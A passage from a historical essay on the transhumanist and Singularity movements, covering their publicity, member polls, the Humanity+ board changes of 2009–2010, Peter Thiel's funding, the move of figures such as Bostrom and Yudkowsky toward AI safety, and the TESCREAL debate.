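Horgan had written about science for decades and had shared a stage with Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit. If even he could make this mistake, most newspaper readers had little chance of avoiding it. The Singularity Institute had helped cause the confusion by putting Kurzweil on its board, giving him the keynote and sending his definition of the Singularity to the press.

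### How the movement handled publicity

The World Transhumanist Association turned to celebrities for its TransVision 2007 conference. *TransVision 2007 explores transhuman frontiers* (Kurzweil Library, 2007) listed William Shatner of *Star Trek* first among the keynote speakers, followed by the actor and environmentalist Ed Begley Jr., and named the television journalist Bill Kurtis as master of ceremonies. Charlie Kam, a music producer, paid for the conference. Its theme, "Transhumanity Saving Humanity", presented transhumanists as people who wanted to help everyone rather than as a future ruling class.

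The celebrities drew attention to the conference but did not change what reporters wrote about. *New Scientist* named Shatner and Begley but quoted neither. The Center for Bioethics and Culture took their presence as a sign that the movement wanted to go mainstream, then attacked its ideas as before. The famous names did not fill the hall either. Reason's *Freezing or Uploading?* (2007) reported about 200 participants, whom it called a "quirky group", while the Summit drew about 600 two months later with AI researchers on the programme. The meetings differed in city, length and price, so the comparison is rough, but experts seem to have drawn people at least as well as actors did.

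The association then changed its name to Humanity+, or H+ for short, dropping the word "transhumanist". The new name suggested improving humanity instead of departing from it, which suited an organisation whose best-known critic had accused it of wanting to leave human nature behind. But obscurity may have been a bigger problem than hostility. An essay in the first issue of the association's h+ Magazine (2008) described telling people about transhumanism and only rarely seeing "a glimmer of recognition". The writer thought people needed to know about it because many technologies were about to change their lives at once, and preparing for them would take knowledge from several fields.

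The Singularity Institute's leaders learned to make statements that reporters could use as headlines. According to Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010), Vassar said at the 2010 Summit that everyone would either be killed by robots or live forever. This brought the danger into press coverage, but it left out the outcomes between those extremes and gave reporters the image of killer robots that Yudkowsky had spent years telling people to avoid.

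When *Time* put immortality on its cover, people close to the movement were mostly pleased. Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity* (2011) called the coverage "generally favorable". In Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, Bailey found it "pretty respectful", though he wondered whether appearing on the cover of such a "stodgy" magazine meant that the idea was past its best. MIRI wanted people to worry about AI, and the article gave that subject about a hundred words. MIRI still cited it later as evidence of the Summit's importance, presumably because a *Time* cover story impressed donors and speakers regardless of its content.

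Critics also responded to what transhumanists published themselves. When the science-fiction writer Charles Stross doubted the Singularity and suggested that governments might have good reasons to regulate AI research heavily, Michael Anissimov answered on his blog that "Governments are not going to stop us". He wrote that supporters would move to another country if one shut the work down, and that they would do whatever it took "within reason". The New Atlantis replied that people who believe a goal is necessary soon find almost any means reasonable, compared him with the communists, and called his attitude "crusading totalitarianism". The charge was heavy for a blog post, but Anissimov had directly stated that voters and regulators should have no say.

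## How far the Singularity took over the movement, and where its people went

Reporters who went to a Summit met people who had paid to hear about the Singularity. Most members of the World Transhumanist Association cannot have been at the 2007 Summit, since the association had about 5,000 members that year and about 600 people attended. Hughes surveyed the members several times in the 2000s, and their answers help to test his later claim that believers in the Singularity had taken over the movement.

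### What the members believed

More than 1,100 members answered the surveys of 2004 and 2005. In *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, Hughes (2007) listed the ten statements with the most support, which he wanted to use as a short test of whether somebody was a transhumanist. None of them was about the Singularity. The most popular, with 95 per cent agreement, was that people have a right to use technology to extend their abilities. Eighty per cent thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer, and 78 per cent would consider uploading if it was the only way to continue as a conscious person.

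Many members may still have believed in the Singularity. The tenth statement, which would let parents have children by cloning once it is safe, had 76 per cent support, so three quarters of the members could have expected a Singularity without its reaching the top ten. Most of the ten statements also concern what people want or think right, whereas the Singularity is a forecast. But Hughes could evidently identify transhumanists without asking about it. Agreeing with half of his ten statements was enough to pass the test, and 96 per cent of the transhumanists in the survey passed. The New Atlantis, which had little sympathy for the movement, agreed that the desire for biological enhancement was more common among transhumanists than the desire for robots and AI, and that it defined them better.

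One question in the 2007 survey was more closely related to the Singularity. Almost a third of respondents expected new technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", according to *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008). Reynolds, who wrote for a group critical of genetic enhancement, took "cataclysmic" to mean harmful, and was surprised that so many members would promote technologies they expected to end badly. Some respondents may have taken it to mean only very large. The deadline is also a problem, because Kurzweil's date for the Singularity was 2045, so anyone who agreed with him exactly should have answered no.

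Hughes seems to have relied on this survey in 2012, when he wrote that only a minority of transhumanists expected a Singularity by 2050. The survey question gave a date earlier than 2050 and did not use the word "Singularity".

Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported a much higher figure from a poll funded by the Terasem Movement, a group interested in uploading. The poll drew 818 replies in nine days. Asked what would happen in the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5 per cent chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity". Another 26 per cent expected slow progress, 13 per cent the spread of people through the solar system, and fewer than 4 per cent extinction. The poll had no option for people who believed in accelerating progress but not in a Singularity.

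Pellissier found many of his respondents through David Orban and Alex Lightman. Orban, who had written up the 2009 Summit, announced the poll to about 12,000 contacts on three social networks, and Lightman, a former executive director of Humanity+, announced it to another 8,500. Amara Angelica, who edited Kurzweil's news site, refused to link to the poll because she doubted its privacy and methods.

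In the last of these polls, in 2013, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Hughes's think tank, asked its own readers about singularitarianism by name. Hughes (2013) reported in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* that almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither.

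| Year | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Members of the WTA | Will technology cause abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2040? | Almost a third said yes |
| 2012 | People who saw a link online | Which of six futures do you predict? | 56.5 per cent chose the Singularity |
| 2013 | Readers of the IEET | Do you support singularitarianism? | Almost half said yes |
| 2013 | Readers of the IEET | Will technology cause abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050? | About 41 per cent said yes |

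The rise in the table from a third to a half over about five years may not mean that belief in the Singularity grew, because the polls surveyed three different groups and asked different questions. The questions in the first and last rows are the most similar, but the later one allowed ten more years for technology to develop. All the respondents were also volunteers, who probably cared more about the subject than people who ignored the polls.

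The 41 per cent figure combines two of Hughes's results. Of those who supported singularitarianism, 52 per cent expected the abrupt change, compared with 31 per cent of everyone else. If just under half of the readers were supporters, about 41 per cent of all readers expected the change, and roughly four in ten of those who expected it were not supporters. Hughes concluded that it was unclear what supporters meant by the Singularity. He added that some of them might expect every Singularity except their preferred one to be a disaster.

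Support for longer life was broader. In the 2012 poll, 80 per cent chose radical life extension as one of their top ambitions, the same share that had favoured very long lives in 2005. Pellissier, who was 60, was surprised that respondents mostly under 30 were so concerned about death. The 2005 and 2012 questions also differed, but there is no sign that the Singularity had displaced the older hope of longer life. Many transhumanists seem to have added the newer hope to the older one, and about a third of the transhumanists in the 2013 poll were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism.

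### The contest for the board

In 2012 Hughes wrote that libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board. By his account, they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, the economist Milton Friedman's grandson, who wanted to build self-governing cities at sea. Hughes said they had dominated the movement ever since, with Peter Thiel's funding. This change of leaders does not show that the members changed their minds.

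Hughes was on the losing side, so his account needs checking against notices published at the time. Many of these survive because the Mormon Transhumanist Association (MTA) was affiliated with the WTA and its voting members could vote in WTA elections. Directors served for two years, and half the terms ended each January. The MTA's *2008 World Transhumanist Association Board Elections* (2008) listed eight candidates for five seats. The MTA's next notice, *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008), reported that five more terms were ending and that two other directors were leaving early for new projects.

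Anyone who paid dues could run for the Humanity+ board and vote in the election. George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist on the board of Hughes's institute, told readers in Sentient Developments' *I'm running for the Humanity+ Board* (2009) that they could join for $50 and vote for him the following week. A hundred new voters would have cost $5,000, so a small organised group could probably have swung the election. But anyone could recruit voters, and Dvorsky was doing so for Hughes's side.

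The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) listed five directors with two-year terms and three with one-year terms. Adding Bostrom and Hughes, who still had a year to serve, gives a board of ten.

| Director in 2009 | Term ended | What happened in January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | 2011 | Became chair |
| Mike LaTorra | 2011 | Stayed |
| Sonia Arrison | 2011 | Stayed |
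| Todd Huffman | 2011 | Stayed |
| George Dvorsky | 2011 | Stepped down a year early |
| Mike Treder | 2010 | Stepped down |
| Nick Bostrom | 2010 | Stepped down |
| James Hughes | 2010 | Stepped down |
| Patri Friedman | 2010 | Did not stand again |
| Jonas Lamis | 2010 | Did not stand again |

This does not look like a purge of the left in 2009. Dvorsky and Treder, both colleagues of Hughes at the IEET, got seats at the same time as Friedman. With Hughes and Bostrom, the institute's founders, they held four of the ten seats. The IEET also counted Goertzel and LaTorra as its own, although Goertzel was then the Singularity Institute's director of research and could equally be counted on the other side. Hughes was still the board's secretary that August. According to *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+* (Clement, 2009), he sent out the press release about Lightman's appointment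 himself.

The movement's left wing went a year later. On 8 January 2010, IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were stepping down after eight years. The announcement mentioned no quarrel, but such announcements often leave quarrels out. One reader called the departure a "divorce" between the two organisations, and another thanked Hughes for putting up with "all those rightists" for so long. Dvorsky gave up a seat he could have kept for another year, so he wasn't voted out, but he may have left because he disliked the way things were going.

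The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2010 Humanity+ Board Elections* (2009) invited candidates for six seats. The association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) lists ten people, including Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute, and Natasha Vita-More, who had led the Extropy Institute in its last years. Friedman, the only new director Hughes named, did not stand again after serving for one year.

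Hughes had also begun to withdraw long before the disputed election. In November 2006, Sentient Developments' *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006) reported that he had resigned as executive director to put more effort into the IEET. Giulio Prisco, the association's vice-chair, succeeded him.

The best statement of the opposing view comes from a supporter of life extension who was not a candidate. During the voting, Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) complained that the association wanted to look unthreatening and spent too much time on policy and government. Its author preferred "suitably outrageous extremes, freedom, and getting things done directly". The complaint is partly libertarian, but its main point is that the association had become dull. Hughes himself later blamed the association's tameness for the rise of the Singularitarians.

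The membership does not appear to have moved to the right. In Hughes's surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. In Pellissier's 2012 poll, liberals, socialists and Marxists together made up 54 per cent and libertarians 27 per cent, the same ratio. This supports part of what Hughes said, because a board with no technoprogressive leaders would have represented such a membership poorly. But the notices suggest that his side lost the board in 2010, a year later than he said, and they don't show to what extent his allies were forced out by his opponents or chose to leave.

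The Singularitarians are also hard to describe as a separate group that took over from outside. In the first version of his 2002 paper, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, Hughes wrote that most Extropians already believed in the Singularity. If he was right, many of the people who gained influence in 2009 and 2010 were the movement's oldest members or their friends. Vita-More had been a transhumanist longer than Hughes.

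### What Thiel paid for

Some on the left had expected rich backers to decide the matter. *Democracy at the Transhumapalooza* (2007), a post on Dale Carrico's blog Amor Mundi, predicted that they would steer the movement towards its most reactionary members, while its democrats gave it respectability and cover. Carrico named Thiel as someone to watch. He wrote the post fifteen months before the 2009 election, so he could not have based his theory on the result.

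Thiel gave money to the Singularity Institute. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quoted his pledge for 2007, which was $200,000 to match other people's gifts and $50,000 more if donors met half of the challenge within 45 days. This was a lot of money for an institute with a handful of staff.

He promised more money to ageing research. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, de Grey's charity, most of it on condition that other donors gave too. That was fourteen times the maximum he could have paid under his 2007 pledge to the Singularity Institute, although he spread it over several years. Fight Aging! described the two charities as friendly competitors that shared major donors, volunteers and meeting places.

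Thiel's money therefore helps explain how the Singularity Institute could afford staff and conferences, but not why the Singularity gained more attention than ageing did. His funding is also not evidence that he bought the association's board. Hughes described Thiel's support for the Singularity Institute, the Methuselah Foundation and Friedman's project for cities at sea, but identified no gift to Humanity+. The strongest link between Thiel and the board is Friedman, who sat on it for a year while Thiel was funding his main work.

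### From transhumanism to AI safety

On another reading, the Singularity's advocates won the movement over and then left it. Many of the people who cared most about superintelligence built careers elsewhere, while Humanity+ continued to cover life extension, brain implants, art and AI.

The Singularity Institute is often said to have left the transhumanist movement in January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It changed its name partly because it had sold the old one, along with the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. But it had chosen to sell the Summit, its most public event, and it chose a new name that describes a field of research. Someone new to the institute would probably not have guessed from that name that it grew out of a movement for living longer.

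Some of the people who left went on to build AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning and Legg on measuring machine intelligence. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the same year. Hassabis used the Summit to meet Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Legg had known Goertzel for about ten years. In 2011, Legg told LessWrong that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century.

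Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this because Yudkowsky is his best-known critic, but it also fits the history of the Summits, whose organizers feared superintelligence yet gave people who wanted to build it a chance to meet a rich investor.

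| Person | In the 2000s | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Co-founder of the WTA | Wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | Campaigned to stop the building of superintelligence |
| Ray Kurzweil | Advocate of accelerating change | Joined Google in 2012 |
| Ben Goertzel | Singularity Institute and WTA | Chaired Humanity+ and went on trying to build AI |
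| Natasha Vita-More | President of the Extropy Institute | Became a leader of Humanity+ |
| Max More | Founder of the Extropians | Ran the cryonics organisation Alcor from 2011 |
| Aubrey de Grey | SENS | Continued to work on ageing |
| James Hughes | Secretary of the WTA | Continued to run the IEET |

Of the eight, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who worried most about superintelligence, moved to research institutes and then into public debate about AI. Those who mainly wanted better bodies or longer lives mostly stayed in transhumanist organisations or in medicine. Goertzel fits neither description because he led the old movement while working on AI. These eight are the best-known names, and ordinary members may have behaved differently.

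Both readings could be true of different years. Advocates of the Singularity ran the movement's best-known event from 2006 and had a strong position on the association's board by 2010. By 2013 the most influential of them no longer needed the association, the Summit or the word "Singularity". Their quick departure makes it unlikely that the libertarians among them wanted to control transhumanism.

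Some people left the movement's organisations but kept its beliefs. Yudkowsky, for example, still hoped that people would become much more than human. The dispute over the movement's legacy is about how much that hope still matters.

### TESCREAL

In 2023 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had led research on AI ethics at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres began using the acronym TESCREAL for seven related sets of ideas. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is the hope that posthuman minds will spread through space. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

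Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what people can, became a dominant goal of the AI industry. Gebru and Torres answer that much of the motive comes from these seven ideologies, whose values they trace to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In the reference article *TESCREAL*, Torres describes the ideologies as a single movement that dates from the early 1990s and became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015.

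The history of people and money supports much of this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came out of the transhumanist email lists. Bostrom gave longtermists some of their main arguments, and Yudkowsky influenced the founders of two leading AI companies. Thiel donated to both of the movement's favourite causes and invested in DeepMind. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's account of the billionaires who funded this work, including Thiel.

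This explains how the race began better than it explains how large it has become. When DeepMind started, few investors took general AI seriously, so it mattered that some founders and funders already believed in it. Once chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, a company could spend heavily on AI for profit, even if no one on its board was interested in transhumanism.

The link with eugenics is harder to judge, because the two sides use the word differently. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the eugenicists he worked among wanted to influence who had children, and some governments sterilised people by force, whereas almost all the members Hughes surveyed thought individuals have a right to choose their own enhancements. Gebru and Torres answer that voluntary enhancement is a second wave of the same project if it still ranks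 some kinds of people above others. Their charge is fair against a transhumanist who thinks people with lower abilities have less worth, but wanting a vaccine against Alzheimer's disease, for example, doesn't require that belief.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on their account of the history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a particular use. According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that a system with no defined use cannot be built safely, because nobody can say what to test it for. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion about existing methods from very different premises.

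### Does anyone believe the whole bundle?

The most common objection to the acronym is that it counts people as believers because they know believers. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that it describes something real. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence descended from ours should spread across the stars. They disagree about AI, which Yudkowsky thinks will probably kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

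Brennan objects that Torres infers shared beliefs from these shared assumptions. An effective altruist can be convinced that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman. The 2013 poll is consistent with this objection. A quarter of the IEET's readers supported transhumanism but not singularitarianism, even though transhumanists founded the website. If those two views don't always go together among these readers, it would be surprising if all seven TESCREAL ideologies did among AI engineers.

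Torres said in the Tribune interview *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) that singularitarianism had emerged as a "cohesive doctrine" in the 1990s and early 2000s. That description fits the *Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky wrote to define such a doctrine, but not the people who later supported singularitarianism in polls, only half of whom agreed about what would happen by 2050.

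The 2024 paper is more careful than some of its defenders and critics suggest. Globaia's data file of the people and ideologies listed in the paper includes the caution that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of them, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas. The paper's claim is about what drives the AI race, so it could be true even if most engineers had never heard of Extropianism. In that case, it would depend on a small number of founders and donors, and the evidence would have to come from what each of them has said and done.

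R. U. Sirius, who had edited the association's magazine, interviewed Torres in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* He asked whether many people really accept the whole bundle, and promised to put the question to readers and to veterans of the movement. A good survey of this kind, with a proper sample of people who build or fund AI, would do more to settle the dispute than another history of the ideas.

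### Hughes defends the people he had criticised

Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh opposed the thesis in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes did so even though he had accused libertarians and Singularitarians of using Thiel's money to dominate the movement, and had written in 2013 that singularitarianism attracted rich libertarians who thought it made inequality and global warming irrelevant. He and Sennesh were still arguing about the acronym in 2025, in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

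They shared some of Gebru and Torres's objections to the ideologies, and more of their objections to the elites. But they thought the two had ignored the progressive wing of each ideology and made it harder for the left to think about the future at all. Scholars have found plenty of evidence for such a wing. *Cosmos-politanism*, a study of transhumanists' plans for world order since the First World War, describes both socialist and liberal plans, from a Marxist world state to a society run entirely by markets.

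Hughes's two positions are consistent, because a rich minority can control a movement's organisations without making its ideas reactionary, just as a dictator can seize a socialist party. His earlier account is still useful evidence for Gebru and Torres's claim that a few wealthy men had great influence over where transhumanist ideas led. "Conspiracy theory" is an unfair description of much of their argument, because conspiracies are secret, while the Summits published their programmes and the Singularity Institute thanked its donors by name.

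Others have used the critics' own method against them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the charge of "millenarianism" to debates among theologians and political thinkers in the early and mid-twentieth century. This may be true, but it is no more decisive than the link between transhumanism and eugenics, because an argument has to be judged by its reasons, wherever it came from.

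### What Yudkowsky still wants

In October 2025, Torres applied the thesis to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a halt to work on superintelligence. Torres argued that the book hides that Yudkowsky and Soares eventually want a superintelligence, because they expect a controllable one to bring immortality, uploading and the settlement of space. Their institute said in a footnote to a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic".

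Torres then distinguished "terminal" extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from "final" extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to the second. In Torres's view, an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill people, and even a controlled one would help posthumans to replace them.

The quotations Torres collected show that Yudkowsky is still a transhumanist. He has spoken of "a glorious transhumanist future" and wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once parents could have enhanced ones. He has also said that he would sacrifice humanity for godlike beings who cared about one another and enjoyed life, if that were the only reliable way to create them. Many readers who agree with his warnings about AI would be appalled by that and have good reason to want to know it.

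But Yudkowsky added that people do not face this choice. Someone who would give up a thing in an extreme case may still value it highly, so the remark does not show that he is indifferent to whether humanity survives. He has also long written against death. His hopes were hardly secret, since Torres found them in public interviews and on the website of Yudkowsky's institute. It is fair to complain, though, that a reader who knows only the book would not learn of them.

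The book's argument doesn't depend on those hopes. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, someone who wants humans to stay as they are has as much reason to stop it as someone who wants to be uploaded. Torres accepts that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and also wants work on it to stop. Torres thinks nobody could ever control one and wants a permanent ban, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would allow people to build one once they know how to do it safely. Under either policy, a government would begin by shutting down the same projects.
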